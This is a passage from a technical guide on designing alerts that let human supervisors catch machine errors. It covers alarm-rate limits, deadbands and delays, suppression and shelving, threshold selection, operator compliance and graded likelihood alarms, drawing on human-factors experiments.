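The rationale for the target of one alarm per ten minutes is that an operator needs about that long to assess a situation, correct it and see the process recover. That is plausible, but the figures did not come from experiments. David Strobhar, an engineer specializing in control rooms, told Automation World for *Consortium Reports New Findings on Alarm Rates* (2010) that EEMUA based its targets on consensus estimates and that ISA essentially adopted the same numbers. Many plants missed these targets. Chemical Processing's *How Many Alarms Can an Operator Handle?* describes a survey of 37 consoles that found an average of 2.3 alarms per ten minutes in normal operation.

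Researchers at Louisiana State University then tested the numbers with more than 30 students, who ran a pipeline simulator at rates from one to 20 alarms per ten minutes. The students responded equally fast at every rate up to ten and slowed down at 20. *Empirically evaluating and developing alarm rate standards for liquid pipeline control room* (2015), which reports the same slowdown at 20, recommends a limit of one alarm a minute, ten times the target for steady operation.

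*Performance of control room operators in alarm management* (Buddaraju, 2011) tested 25 working pipeline and refinery operators for an hour at a time, at rates of 15 to 30 alarms per ten minutes. Response times differed significantly between the rates of 25 and 30. According to Chemical Processing, a queue of alarms began to build up at 30, and the operators kept up with the more important ones by giving less time to the rest. A queue is expected at that rate, because 30 alarms at almost 26 seconds each take about 13 minutes to handle and another 30 arrive every ten minutes.

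These operators did nothing but answer alarms, so the results show an upper limit for that kind of alarm. For a low-confidence alert, it is safer to calculate a limit from the work involved. A supervisor who needs three minutes to check an alert and can spare a fifth of each hour has time for four alerts an hour.

### Deadbands and delays

Many alarms repeat because a measurement hovers around its limit. The IChemE Safety Centre calls an alarm "chattering" if it switches on and off repeatedly within a short time, and "fleeting" if it comes and goes quickly without repeating. A confidence score can produce both kinds of alarm, since small changes in the input push it back and forth across the threshold while the machine's situation stays the same.

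A deadband gives the alert separate limits for starting and stopping. If the threshold is a 20% chance of error and the deadband is 5 points, the alert starts when the score reaches 20% and ends only when it falls below 15%. Small fluctuations around the threshold then don't trigger new alerts, and the first alert comes as early as before. But the alert stays on for longer, and if a second problem starts before the score has dropped below 15%, the supervisor gets no new alert. The deadband also weakens the guarantee a calibrated score provides, because an alert has at least a 20% chance of being right when it starts but may have only a 15% chance a few seconds later.

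An on-delay holds back the alert until the score has stayed above the threshold for a set time. It removes fleeting alerts, but it also delays every remaining alert and misses real problems that are shorter than the delay. An off-delay keeps an alert active until the score has stayed below the threshold for a set time. Like a deadband, it merges repeated alerts without delaying the first one, but it can hide a second problem.

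Whether an on-delay is safe depends on how quickly problems develop. A 12-second delay would have removed almost a third of the en-route conflict alerts that Allendoerfer and colleagues studied, but it would also have left 12 seconds less to respond to every other alert. The controller, pilot and aircraft need at least 20 seconds to react.

The IChemE Safety Centre says chattering can be a sign of faulty hardware as well as of missing deadbands and delays, so a filter that stops the chattering may hide a failing sensor. Logging the unfiltered threshold crossings lets an engineer find the fault later.

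### An invented example with a flickering score

Suppose a delivery robot estimates once a second the chance that it has lost track of its position, and alerts a remote supervisor when the estimate reaches 20%. Suppose its estimates over 18 seconds are 12, 21, 17, 14, 12, 13, 19, 22, 18, 23, 19, 24, 26, 23, 19, 25, 28 and 31%. The 21% in second 2 is a false alarm caused by a passing truck. From second 8 onward, the robot is lost.

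The designer compares four rules. The deadband is 5 points, and the on-delay requires the condition to last at least two seconds.

| Rule | Alerts start at second | Number of alerts | Warning time lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold only | 2, 8, 10, 12, 16 | 5 | none |
| Deadband | 2, 8 | 2 | none |
| On-delay | 14, 18 | 2 | 6 seconds |
| Deadband, then on-delay | 10 | 1 | 2 seconds |

The on-delay works poorly alone because each dip below 20% restarts its timer. With a deadband in front of it, the timer keeps running through the dips to 18% and 19%, and the supervisor gets a single alert two seconds after the trouble starts. A designer who adds both filters should therefore check that the delay acts on the deadband's output.

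Whether a two-second delay is acceptable depends on the time available. If the robot will roll into a road at second 20 and the supervisor needs nine seconds to look at the video and stop it, an alert at second 8 leaves three seconds to spare and an alert at second 10 leaves one. An alert at second 14 comes three seconds too late. The designer should repeat the comparison on stored scores from many real failures, paying most attention to the fastest ones, because the delay could average two seconds and still use up all the available time in a few cases.

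Repeat alerts also distort the PPV. With the threshold alone, four of the five alerts belong to the real problem, so the PPV is 0.8. The deadband merges those four into one, which lowers the PPV to 0.5 even though the supervisor has lost only repeat alerts. The designer should therefore count each continuous episode of trouble once before comparing settings.

A machine that produces separate outputs, such as answers or documents, can send repeated alerts even though it has no score that changes from second to second. For instance, it may flag 40 invoices because it can't read one supplier's new logo. The remedy is to group the alerts by cause and show one entry with a count. However, this hides any invoice that also has a different problem, unless the supervisor can open the group and see each case.

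### Suppression by operating state and temporary shelving

Some alerts are useful only in certain operating states. A low-flow alarm is important while a pump is running, but low flow is expected when someone has switched the pump off. Suppression by operating state stops the system from announcing an alarm in states where it needs no action. The designer lists the machine's operating states, works out which alerts need no action in each, chooses signals that identify the state reliably, and tests that the alerts come back when it ends. EEMUA's guide includes an example of a hazard study that reviews the operating modes and the alarms in question before they are suppressed.

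A rule that suppresses alarms according to the system's state works only if the system has that state right. An error like the one at Milford Haven, where the control system showed a shut valve as open, would make the rule suppress the wrong alarms. The risk is greater for low-confidence alerts, because a machine that is wrong about its surroundings may also be wrong about its own state. Basing the rule on something the machine doesn't infer, such as a switch that a person has turned, is safer. A rule that never expires is even more dangerous, as the inhibited low-altitude warning on Guam showed.

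The rule can also depend on the supervisor's situation. Conklin, Gao and North (2026), in *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability*, propose this for a sailor who watches a submarine's cybersecurity display alongside other duties. Their system would estimate how busy the crew is from signals such as depth, nearby vessels and recent maneuvers, and hold back low-value alerts when the load is high. Because an intrusion does the most damage at those times, the system would separately estimate exposure to attack and let more alerts through when it rises. It would also keep every hidden case for later audit and send people regular samples to review. Conklin, Gao and North have not yet tested whether the load estimate predicts how well people review alerts, and they would accept a finding that it adds nothing.

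Shelving lets the operator choose to hide a nuisance alarm. A shelved alarm disappears from the list and does not sound again until somebody unshelves it or a time limit runs out. This suits a known fault that will take an hour to repair. But the condition may get worse in the meantime, or the operator on the next shift may not know that the alarm is hidden. A short time limit and a permanently visible list of shelved alerts reduce both risks. If supervisors keep shelving the same alert, the designer should fix or remove it. The IChemE Safety Centre includes shelved alarms among its measures of how well a system works in stable conditions.

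### What the techniques would remove in hospitals

Hospitals can apply the same techniques to patient monitors by changing default limits, adding delays or silencing alarms in known situations. The records from the Adelaide operating rooms that Watson and colleagues observed give a rough idea of the effect. Sounding an alarm only once each time a patient crossed a limit would have removed almost two thirds of the sounds, but staff would have had no reminder if nobody had dealt with the first one.

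Suppressing alarms while patients were waking up would have silenced about a quarter of the threshold crossings, and only one of those led to a response. But it could also hide breathing problems that occur while a patient is waking. Silencing only the sensors that staff have disconnected would remove fewer alarms but hide far fewer real problems.

In the newborn unit that Joshi and colleagues filmed, a 10-second delay would have removed about half of the most common type of critical alarm. Nurses who were not already in the room usually took more than 90 seconds to arrive, so ten more seconds would usually have made little difference. The same delay might matter a great deal for an alarm about a lethal heart rhythm, so such alarms need their own settings.

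Estimates like these can make a delay look safer than it is, because some short alarms end when a nurse is already helping the patient, and an alarm archive may not show this. A hospital that changes its settings therefore needs to measure not only noise but also response times for alarms that required action, and to record any harm to patients after an alarm that the new settings delayed or removed. Collecting enough of these cases takes time because so few ward alarms need action.

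### Whether fewer alerts bring better responses

There is decent evidence that cutting alerts can leave responses unchanged. In *Sorting the Wheat from the Chaff*, Stanton et al. had people pick out target alarms from a stream of others. Changing the share of targets from 2% to 6% or 10% did not affect how well people detected them, but changing the pace from one alarm every second to one every eight seconds did. They concluded that designers should focus more on defining alarms properly and presenting them well than on blocking alarms that have already gone off. The students on the pipeline simulator responded no faster when they got one alarm every ten minutes than when they got ten. In the Swedish emergency departments, staff confirmed alarms almost as quickly when there were many more of them.

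Part of the explanation is that these studies either measured the wrong thing for this purpose or covered too narrow a range. The target shares of 2% to 10% are all very low. In the chemical-plant experiment, the large rise in responses came between PPVs of 0.5 and 0.7, so cutting false alerts enough to raise the PPV from 0.02 to 0.10 would still leave it far below that range. The pipeline experiments varied the number of alarms, not how many of them were true, and gave people no other work that a needless alarm could interrupt.

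But the objection is right about cuts that remove true and false alerts alike. If a filter removes a share r_t of the true alerts and a share r_f of the false ones, then

new ratio of true to false alerts = old ratio × (1 − r_t) / (1 − r_f)

The invented system in the first section gives 45 true alerts and 95 false ones, a PPV of 0.32. A filter that removes half of the true alerts and half of the false ones cuts the workload in half but leaves the PPV at 0.32, so supervisors have no more reason to believe an alert than before. Removing 57 false alerts and 2 true ones instead raises the PPV to 0.53.

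If supervisors behaved like the students in the chemical plant, they would have caught about 15 of the 50 wrong outputs before the second filter. The students with a PPV of 0.5 answered nearly half of their alarms on average. At that rate, supervisors would answer about 21 of the 43 true alerts left after the filter, and so catch about six more wrong outputs even though the filter hides two true alerts. If supervisors already answer every alert, the filter saves them work but makes them miss two more wrong outputs. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm those two would do.

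The way alarms are displayed can matter as well as their number. At 20 alarms per ten minutes, the students did about 40% better when the screen grouped alarms by priority than when it listed them by time. Among Buddaraju's working operators, the difference was too small to rule out chance, possibly because only 5% of their alarms were high priority, compared with a third of the students'. Even so, 80% of the operators preferred the grouped list.

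A plant can also meet a target for its alarm rate in the wrong way, by shelving and suppressing alarms until the control room is quiet whatever the state of the process. Removing alerts has worked if supervisors answer the remaining true alerts more often or sooner, and if the removed alerts turn out not to have mattered. To check the removed alerts, the designer can keep recording them in the background for a few weeks and compare them with the failures that occurred.

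## Choosing the alert threshold

After removing needless alerts, the designer has to decide how doubtful an output must be to trigger an alert. The textbook method finds the threshold that would work best if every alert triggered an automatic response. In practice a person decides whether to respond, and the share of alerts that people answer depends on the PPV, which changes with the threshold. Wickens and Colcombe credit Pollack and Madans (1964) with first studying the joint performance of the person and the alert system, and Sorkin and Woods (1985) with analyzing it in detail.

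### The best threshold for the machine alone

Let b be the base rate, F the cost of a needless response and M the cost of a miss, as before. Botzer, Meyer and colleagues, in *User Settings of Cue Thresholds for Binary Categorization Decisions*, give the standard rule, which in these symbols is:

likelihood ratio at the threshold = [(1 − b) / b] × [F / M]

The likelihood ratio of a score is how many times more likely a critical case is to get that score than an uncritical one. The rule calls for a higher threshold when critical events are rarer or needless responses are worse. If the score is a calibrated probability of error, the rule simplifies to giving an alert whenever that probability is above F / (F + M), where F is how bad a needless response is and M is how bad a miss is. This is the same rule as for a single response, applied to the least certain alert the system gives. If a miss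 is 13 times as bad as a needless response, the system should give an alert when the chance of error is above 1 in 14, or about 7%.

This threshold gives the best possible result only if supervisors answer every alert.

### How much compliance a liberal threshold needs

Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk, in *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems*, used alarm systems with a d′ of 1.7 in the simulated chemical plant, where 30 of every 100 containers were faulty. The liberal threshold in the table below comes from their red-or-green system, and the conservative one is a cut-off within a graded system they also tested.

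| Per 100 cases, 30 of them critical | Liberal | Conservative |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts | 68 | 34 |
| True alerts | 29 | 23 |
| False alerts | 39 | 11 |
| Critical events with no alert | 1 | 7 |
| PPV | 0.43 | 0.68 |

If supervisors answer every conservative alert, they catch 23 events. If they answer a share c of the liberal alerts, they catch 29c. They catch more events with the liberal threshold only if c is above 23/29, or about 79%. For any two thresholds, this break-even level is the conservative hit rate divided by the liberal one. If supervisors answer only some of the conservative alerts, the break-even level is that ratio multiplied by the share they answer.

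The calculation assumes that supervisors cannot tell true alerts from false ones and so answer the same share of each. Supervisors who can tell them apart break even at a lower overall response rate. Under the liberal threshold, suppose they answer 85% of true alerts and 41% of false ones, or 60% overall. They catch about 25 events, more than under the conservative threshold, even though 60% is well below the calculated break-even rate.

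The students had only the alarm to go on. They answered 38 of the 68 liberal alarms, or 56%, which would catch about 16 events. In an earlier experiment with the same PPV, which Wiczorek and colleagues also describe, students answered about 70%, enough to catch 20. Both rates are below the 79% break-even level, but that level assumes people answer every conservative alert, and they may not. In the chemical-plant group with a PPV of 0.7, students answered roughly 90% of alarms on average. At that rate, the conservative threshold catches about 21 events and the break-even level drops to 71%. The conservative threshold then has a clear advantage over the liberal one if people answer 56% of liberal alarms, but almost none if they answer 70%.

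### Costly misses

So far the comparison has counted only the events caught. Including needless responses, the liberal threshold is better if

(29c − 23) × M > (39c − 11) × F

The left side is the harm prevented by catching more events, and the right side is the cost of the additional needless responses. If supervisors answer all the conservative alerts, this gives:

| Share of liberal alerts answered | Liberal threshold is better if one miss is worse than |
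|---|---|
| 100% | 4.7 needless responses |
| 90% | 7.8 needless responses |
| 85% | 13 needless responses |
| 79% or less | no number is high enough |

The last row applies whenever a miss is at least as bad as a needless response. Below the break-even level, the conservative threshold leads to fewer misses, so the case for it gets stronger as misses get worse.

If a miss is 13 times as bad as a needless response, the liberal threshold in the example is about the best one for the machine alone. When supervisors answer every alert, its total harm is 52 (one miss at 13, plus 39 needless responses at 1 each), compared with 102 for the conservative threshold. If they answer 56% of the liberal alerts, its total harm rises to about 201. A designer who looked only at the machine would choose the liberal threshold, and if supervisors behaved like these students, the total harm would be almost double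 that of the conservative one.

But the students faced equal penalties, and people who knew that a miss was 13 times as bad would probably answer more than 56% of the alerts. If they answered 85%, the two thresholds would perform about equally well, so a rise in compliance from 70% to 90% would change which threshold is better.

### Rare failures

If the base rate changes but the thresholds stay the same, the hit rates do not change, so the break-even level is still 79%. The number of alerts people are likely to answer does change. Suppose that only 30 of 1,000 cases are critical. The liberal threshold then gives about 540 false alerts and 29 true ones, a PPV of 0.05. The conservative threshold gives about 152 false alerts and 23 true ones, a PPV of 0.13. With PPVs this low, supervisors are unlikely to answer nearly all the alerts at either threshold.

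The designer could raise the threshold until the PPV is 0.68 again, but with a d′ of 1.7 the system would then catch only about 3 of the 30 events. With a liberal threshold, supervisors would catch more than that if they answered just over a tenth of the alerts. In the chemical plant, the students with a PPV of 0.1 answered about 16%. At that rate, supervisors here would catch four or five events and make 86 needless responses. Neither result is acceptable for anything important. When failures are this rare, no threshold can make up for a mediocre detector, so the designer needs a better detector or a second source of evidence.

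### Problems that grow over time

The conservative threshold may catch the seven missed events later, since a problem's score may rise past the threshold if the problem gets worse. Suppose a machine's chance of error starts at 10% and rises by 5 points a minute. A threshold of 20% gives an alert after two minutes and a threshold of 50% after eight. If the harm begins at minute 15 and the supervisor needs three minutes to respond, both alerts come in time.

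Each event that the conservative threshold catches late but still in time raises the break-even level. If it catches three of the seven this way, it catches 26 events in all, and supervisors would have to answer 90% of the liberal alerts to match it. If it catches six this way, they would have to answer every liberal alert.

Waiting can also improve the evidence. In the recordings of hidden cars that Xu and Sankar used, the system scored moments with an approaching car higher than hazard-free moments in 70% of comparisons over the whole approach, and in 92% during the last second before the car came into view. But a driver can do little in one second. Waiting also doesn't help when the machine produces a wrong answer once and acts on it immediately, or when its confidence stays high throughout an error.

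The designer can test whether a threshold gives enough warning by checking, for each stored failure, when the alert would have fired and how much time would have remained to respond. An alert that leaves too little time counts as a miss.

### Setting an allowance of false alerts

Designers often cannot quantify the harm from a missed event. They can instead decide how many false alerts an hour a supervisor should have to handle, then choose the threshold that catches the most events within that limit. Statisticians call this the Neyman-Pearson approach.

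Suppose a supervisor has time for four alerts an hour and oversees a machine that fails about once an hour. That leaves time for about three false alerts an hour, or 120 in 40 hours of records without failures. The designer merges repeated alerts in those records into episodes and ranks the episodes by their highest score. A threshold just above the 121st score lets through the top 120. The designer then tests this threshold on records not used to choose it, and also measures how many real failures it catches. If it catches too few, the detector has to improve, because allowing more false alerts would overload the supervisor.

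Xu and Sankar set their thresholds in much the same way. They divided their recordings into five parts and used four of them to find the lowest threshold that kept false positives within a set share of the short windows of hazard-free sound. They then tested that threshold on the fifth part, and repeated this until each part had served as the test:

| Limit on false positives per window | False alarms per hour | Alarms actually counted |
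|---|---|---|
| 1% | 58 | 6 |
| 2% | 107 | 11 |
| 5% | 262 | 27 |

An allowance for false alarms is better stated in alerts per hour from the start, because a seemingly strict limit of 1% meant a false alarm almost every minute.

The last column follows from the small sample of hazard-free sound, which lasted only 0.103 hours, so one alarm more or less changes the hourly rate by 9.7. Xu and Sankar's 95% interval for the rate at the 2% limit is 19 to 214 an hour. Showing that a system meets a much lower allowance takes far more data. By the same reasoning as the 3/n estimate, 30 hours without a false alert would show only that the rate is probably below one every ten hours.

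Raising the limit from 2% to 5% increased the number of hidden cars detected from 37 to 39 of the 42 in the test (88% to 93%). The average warning came 2.15 seconds before the car appeared instead of 1.69. But the higher limit also produced about 155 more false alarms an hour.

A limit on false alerts per hour controls the supervisor's workload but not the positive predictive value (PPV), the share of alerts that are correct. With one false alert an hour and a detector that catches every failure, the PPV is 0.9 if the machine fails nine times an hour and 0.1 if it fails once in nine hours.

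### When supervisors set the threshold themselves

Letting supervisors choose their own threshold avoids having to predict their compliance. Wiczorek and Zirk (2019), in *Using warning systems with adaptable thresholds*, compared a fixed low threshold with an adjustable one in a simulated computer-security task. People who could adjust the threshold tended to choose conservative settings. They trusted the system more, reported a lower workload, complied with more alarms and performed better than the group with the fixed threshold. Those more willing to take financial risks chose higher thresholds.

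Part of that benefit may have come from the higher threshold rather than the freedom to choose it. Wiczorek and colleagues cite an experiment by Merkel and Wiczorek (2012) in which a more conservative threshold improved compliance without affecting the overall number of misses. A third group with a fixed conservative threshold would separate the two explanations.

People don't always choose the best threshold. In the first of two experiments by Botzer and colleagues, 72 engineering students set the threshold for a red or green signal that was their only guide to whether a product was faulty. Either 15% or 85% of the products were faulty. Students lost 50 points for one kind of mistake and 120 for the other, and the experimenters switched the two penalties. On average, the students moved the threshold in the right direction, but not far enough. When the penalties were switched, they moved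 it only about a quarter as far as they should have on a logarithmic scale.

Students did best when the screen showed the PPV and NPV that each setting would produce. They lost an average of 8.7 points per product, compared with 11.8 for students who saw neither. A second experiment with 57 students found a larger gap, 7.5 against 12.8. Showing the hit rate and false-alarm rate instead gave results in between. Even with the PPV and NPV on screen, the students responded too little to the penalties. Many said they looked for a setting that was right about 95% of the time for one signal and 85% for the other. Someone who insists on a PPV of 0.85 will set the threshold far too high when a miss is 100 times as bad as a needless response.

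Small errors near the best threshold have little effect on performance. Botzer and colleagues also cite a 1998 experiment by Lehto, Papastavrou and Giffen in which people moved the threshold in the wrong direction about 30% of the time, yet performed almost as well as people whose system set the best threshold automatically.

Supervisors at work have less information than these students, who got feedback after every product. Meyer and Sheridan (2017), in *The Intricacies of User Adjustments of Alerting Thresholds*, name two obstacles: people react strongly to false alerts, and the information needed to find the right setting is hard to collect. A supervisor who handles 50 cases a day, of which 1 in 1,000 is critical, sees a critical case about once every 20 working days. Seeing 30 of them would take well over two years, while false alerts occur every day and give the supervisor a reason to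 raise the threshold.

Supervisors also cannot rely on which threshold feels best. In *Improving Human Decisions by Adjusting the Alerting Thresholds for Computer Alerting Tools*, Gadala, Strigini and Ayton (2021) had 47 people correct texts with a simulated spell-checker. The better threshold depended on both the person's ability and the difficulty of the text. On the easier texts, a more sensitive setting cut the more able users' errors by 30%. But people were not significantly more likely to prefer the setting they had done better with.

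It is hard to tell from users' level of experience alone which threshold they need. Gadala and colleagues point out that novice drivers might need a collision alert that triggers more readily because they overlook dangers, or less readily because a false alert might make them brake suddenly. Only a test with the actual alert and its users can show which effect is larger. A sensible compromise is to let supervisors adjust the threshold within tested limits and to show them how many true alerts, false alerts and misses each setting would have produced on past records.

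### Telling supervisors the false-alarm rate

If the threshold has to stay liberal, explaining it to supervisors might keep them responding. Knocton, Hunter and colleagues (2021) tested this in *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias* with 70 people who searched sonar images for naval mines. Half of the images contained a mine, and an automated aid drew a box around anything it classified as one. The aid had the same sensitivity (d′ = 2.0) at both of its settings. At one setting it gave false alarms on 12% of the images without mines and missed 22% of the mines. At the other it gave false alarms on 24% and missed 10%.

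The people who knew the false-alarm rate trusted the aid more. They were about equally ready to report a mine at both settings, while the uninformed group reported mines more readily when the aid was set to do so. But knowing the rate did not make people significantly better at telling mines from other objects. With the aid at its higher false-alarm rate, both groups did worse at this than they had unaided, after some practice.

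This is weak support for using explanation to solve a cry-wolf problem, because the participants never faced alerts that were mostly false. The PPV was 0.87 at one setting and 0.79 at the other. The script also described the 12% or 24% false-alarm rate as a share of all trials, which was double the true share because half of the images contained mines. This mistake shows how easy it is to misinterpret a false-alarm rate. Knocton and colleagues suggest that future research test the PPV instead. Earlier work on telling people the PPV is mixed. Botzer and colleagues cite one argument that people comply more once they know it and one finding that they become less likely to answer every alarm.

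### The case for a liberal threshold

Designers have a personal reason to avoid misses. If a machine fails without an alert, investigators can ask why the threshold was so high, and the designer or manufacturer may be liable. If the machine gave an alert that nobody answered, the supervisor is the more obvious person to blame. Adjustable thresholds can also shift responsibility, since an organization can point out that the user chose the setting. These incentives don't make a liberal threshold safer, and the designer can still be blamed, as happened when the NTSB asked the FAA to redesign its controllers' alerts. But because the liability risk is real, a designer who chooses a conservative threshold should keep the compliance data and calculations that justify it.

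A better argument for a liberal threshold is that supervisors rely on silence. In the central example, 1 of the 32 cases without an alert is critical with the liberal threshold, compared with 7 of 66 with the conservative one. A supervisor who assumes that cases without alerts are safe won't look for those seven, including any they would have found unaided. Gadala and colleagues cite research in which experts overlooked targets because the computer had not marked them. But they also cite a study of mammograms in which more false prompts made readers miss more possible cancers in the areas without prompts. A liberal threshold makes silence more trustworthy but may make people pay less attention to what the system has not flagged.

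Some false alerts are useful. Gadala and colleagues note that they can give people practice in responding, and that a false alert triggered by something that closely resembles a real target helps people understand what the system can detect. This matters most when true alerts are months apart.

The experimental evidence is also divided. In two experiments, 132 students did three tasks at once. They responded faster to true alarms with the highest threshold when the workload was low, but the system's extra misses canceled out the benefit, and overall performance was best with a low threshold. Zirk, Wiczorek and Manzey (2020) found in *Do We Really Need More Stages?* that people missed fewer critical events with a conservative threshold than with a liberal one. The break-even rule allows both results because a higher threshold helps only if the gain in compliance outweighs the events the system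 no longer reports. A designer who cannot predict the result can test both thresholds in a short trial and count the critical events that supervisors catch with each.

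## Grading alerts by likelihood

A likelihood alarm keeps the liberal threshold, so it misses few critical events, and adds higher thresholds that sort alerts by how likely they are to be true. The supervisor can respond immediately to the alerts most likely to be true and treat the others differently. Most studies use three or four stages, counting silence or a green light as one.

### How extra thresholds divide the alerts

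Wiczorek and colleagues also set three thresholds at once on their chemical-plant detector, which then sorted the containers into four stages. The true and false counts below follow from the PPVs.

| Signal | Containers per 100 | Faulty | Sound | Share faulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red alarm | 16 | 14 | 2 | 0.88 |
| Amber warning | 18 | 9 | 9 | 0.50 |
| Yellow warning | 34 | 6 | 28 | 0.18 |
| Green light | 32 | 1 | 31 | 0.03 |

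Merging rows produces the simpler systems. The liberal binary alarm from the previous section shows red for the top three rows, with a PPV of 0.43, and the conservative one shows red for the top two. The three-stage system in these experiments keeps the 16 red alarms and merges amber and yellow into 52 warnings with a PPV of 0.29. All these systems have an equally good detector and differ only in how much of its score the supervisor can see.

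The odds formula for the PPV also works for a single stage:

true alerts / false alerts in a stage = [b / (1 − b)] × [share of critical cases in the stage / share of uncritical cases in the stage]

For the red stage, the second bracket is 14/30 divided by 2/70, or about 16. It is 2.3 for amber and 0.5 for yellow. Because the yellow figure is below 1, a yellow warning lowers the probability of a fault, from 30% before the container is tested to 18%. The detector gives a warning at this level only because its first threshold is so liberal.

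Grading puts the true alerts in a group small and credible enough for people to respond to, and leaves most of the false ones in a group that they may ignore. The PPV of the alerts as a whole stays at 0.43 no matter how many stages they are divided into.

### The first likelihood alarm

Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz introduced alerts graded by likelihood in *Likelihood Alarm Displays* (1988). They expected busy people to check a low-priority alert when the main task allowed and a high-priority one immediately. Colcombe (2006) describes their test of this in *Integrating Imperfect Automated Aids into a Multi-Task Situations*. People did an easy or hard tracking task while deciding whether a signal was present in a second task. An aid for the second task gave advice by speech or color. It was either binary or had four states: silence or white, "possible signal" or green, "likely signal" or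 yellow, and "urgent signal" or magenta.

The graded aid improved decisions about the signal when tracking was hard. It did not affect the tracking itself, and speech worked no better than color. Only four people took part, so the result is best treated as a sign that the idea could work. Zirk and colleagues note that the extra state came from dividing the non-alert stage in two. The "possible signal" state was therefore a less certain non-alert, whereas the yellow warnings above come from dividing the alerts.

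Bustamante and Bliss (2005), in *Effects of Workload and Likelihood Information on Human Response to Alarm Signals*, found that people with likelihood information answered fewer signals overall, but were more likely to answer true signals than false ones. The benefit similarly depended on workload and was most noticeable when people were busy.

### How people respond to warnings and alarms

Wiczorek and Manzey (2014) compared binary and three-stage alarms in the chemical plant. Among students who had no information besides the alarm, those with the binary system responded to about 70% of its alarms (PPV 0.43). Those with the three-stage system responded to 99% of the alarms (PPV 0.88) and 31% of the warnings (PPV 0.29).

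These rates imply that the binary group caught about 20 of the 30 faulty containers and repaired 27 sound ones, while the three-stage group caught 18 or 19 and repaired only 13 sound ones. Grading therefore halved the unnecessary repairs but may have led to one or two more misses. The students with graded alarms also trusted their system more and completed more chemical orders. Trust may have been higher partly because people count a false alarm as a system error, whereas a false warning indicated only a possible fault.

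In the later experiment by Wiczorek and colleagues, 44 students used a binary, a three-stage or a four-stage system. The average student with the binary system answered 38 of 68 alarms. With three stages, students answered all 16 alarms and 12 of the 52 warnings. With four, they answered all 16 alarms, 12 of the 18 amber warnings and 1 of the 34 yellow ones. Combining these averages with the PPVs gives a rough picture of the results:

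| System | Faults caught, of 30 | Faults missed | Sound containers repaired | Joint d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary, liberal threshold | 16 | 14 | 22 | 0.6 |
| Three stages | 17 | 13 | 11 | 1.2 |
| Four stages | 20 | 10 | 9 | 1.6 |

The students made the fewest wrong decisions with four stages and the most with the binary alarm, and all three differences were statistically significant. They made fewer needless repairs with either graded system than with the binary one. The number of misses did not differ significantly. Catching four more faults out of 30 would be worthwhile, but groups of about 15 people are too small to show whether an improvement of that size is real.

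This time the graded systems did not help students complete more orders. Wiczorek and colleagues suggest that the binary group in the earlier experiment had spent more time on alarms because it answered 70% of them instead of about 55%. A graded system saves time only if people would otherwise answer many of the alerts it demotes to warnings.

Students still showed the cry-wolf effect, but now in response to the warnings. They ignored 33 of 34 yellow warnings, about six of which were true. With equal penalties for a missed fault and a needless repair, ignoring a signal that is true 18% of the time is correct. Where a miss is much worse, those six faults would matter a great deal.

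### A conservative binary alarm as the rival

The four-stage group had treated amber like red and yellow like green, much as if it had a binary alarm with a higher threshold. To test whether such an alarm would work just as well, Zirk and colleagues compared four systems: the liberal binary alarm, the three-stage alarm, the four-stage alarm, and a conservative binary alarm that had its threshold between yellow and amber and a PPV of 0.69.

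Sixty students took part, each assigned to one system. As in the earlier chemical-plant experiments, they learned their system's record in a practice block, then handled 100 containers without feedback while also ordering chemicals. Both kinds of mistake about a container carried the same penalty.

Missing data limited the analysis to 59 students. Zirk and colleagues ranked them all together, once by misses and once by joint sensitivity (d′), from lowest to highest. If the systems had made no difference, each group's average rank would have been about 30.

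| System | PPV of its alerts | Average rank, misses (low is better) | Average rank, joint d′ (high is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal binary | 0.43 | 34.7 | 13.7 |
| Three stages | 0.88 and 0.29 | 39.9 | 23.0 |
| Four stages | 0.88, 0.50 and 0.18 | 31.6 | 31.8 |
| Conservative binary | 0.69 | 14.0 | 51.6 |

The conservative binary alarm was significantly better than each of the others on both measures, although by design it missed more faults than they did. The four-stage system had a higher joint sensitivity than the liberal binary alarm, but the three-stage system did not differ significantly from either. The differences in needless repairs were not quite significant, and all four groups did about equally well at ordering chemicals.

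Everyone with the conservative alarm had the same number of misses and the same number of needless repairs, which suggests that they followed every signal. A person who does this has the same sensitivity as the detector, a d′ of about 1.7, and can't expect to do better without other information. Responding to only a random share of the alerts at a given stage lowers sensitivity, which is why the binary group in the earlier table has a joint d′ of only 0.6 despite using an equally good detector.

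With the four-stage system, 10 of the 14 students ignored nearly all yellow warnings, and half answered nearly all amber ones. A student who did both was in effect using the conservative binary alarm. Students who answered only some amber warnings, or none, missed more faults. But the 15 users of the conservative alarm all tied at rank 14, so about six people with other systems must have missed fewer faults than they did.

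The two reports may not be independent evidence. Zirk and colleagues used the same detector settings as Wiczorek and colleagues, and their sample of 59 students is the same size as the earlier sample of 44 plus one group of 15. They also say they collected their data before an experiment their laboratory published in 2014. If the three groups are the same in both reports, the only new result in the later one comes from the conservative binary group. That result has some support, since Clark, Peyton and Bustamante (2009) found that a graded alarm with a liberal first threshold did no better than a binary alarm that tended to miss events.

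### Whether the result applies outside the laboratory

Zirk and colleagues conclude that designers should set binary thresholds more conservatively where nothing else can prevent the cry-wolf effect. They doubt that many developers would agree to build a system that misses events, and recommend four stages as a compromise. The experiment makes a good case for the conservative alarm, but several of its conditions favor that alarm.

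The students could only repair a container or let it pass, and they had no evidence except the signal. With only two possible responses, extra stages can't improve on a single well-placed threshold, and they may lead people to make worse decisions. Grading is more useful to a supervisor who has a third option, such as slowing the machine down, or whose workload changes. A supervisor can answer amber warnings when there is time and ignore them when busy, which amounts to moving the threshold from minute to minute.

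The base rate of 30% matters even more. If only 30 of 1,000 cases are critical and the thresholds stay where they are, the same detector produces these alerts:

| Signal | Alerts per 1,000 cases | True | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red alarm | 42 | 14 | 0.34 |
| Amber warning | 134 | 9 | 0.07 |
| Yellow warning | 394 | 6 | 0.02 |
| Conservative binary alarm | 175 | 23 | 0.13 |

Students followed the conservative alarm faithfully when 69% of its alerts were true, but they probably would not at 13%. The red alarms would also lose much of their credibility, but answering them would still be the best use of a supervisor's limited time. A supervisor who can answer 42 alerts will catch 14 events by answering the red ones. With a binary alarm, whose alerts all look alike, the same number of answers would catch about six events if the alarm is conservative and about two if it is liberal. Zirk and colleagues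 chose the high base rate to observe enough events in one session. They cite earlier studies in which graded alarms helped most when critical events were rare.

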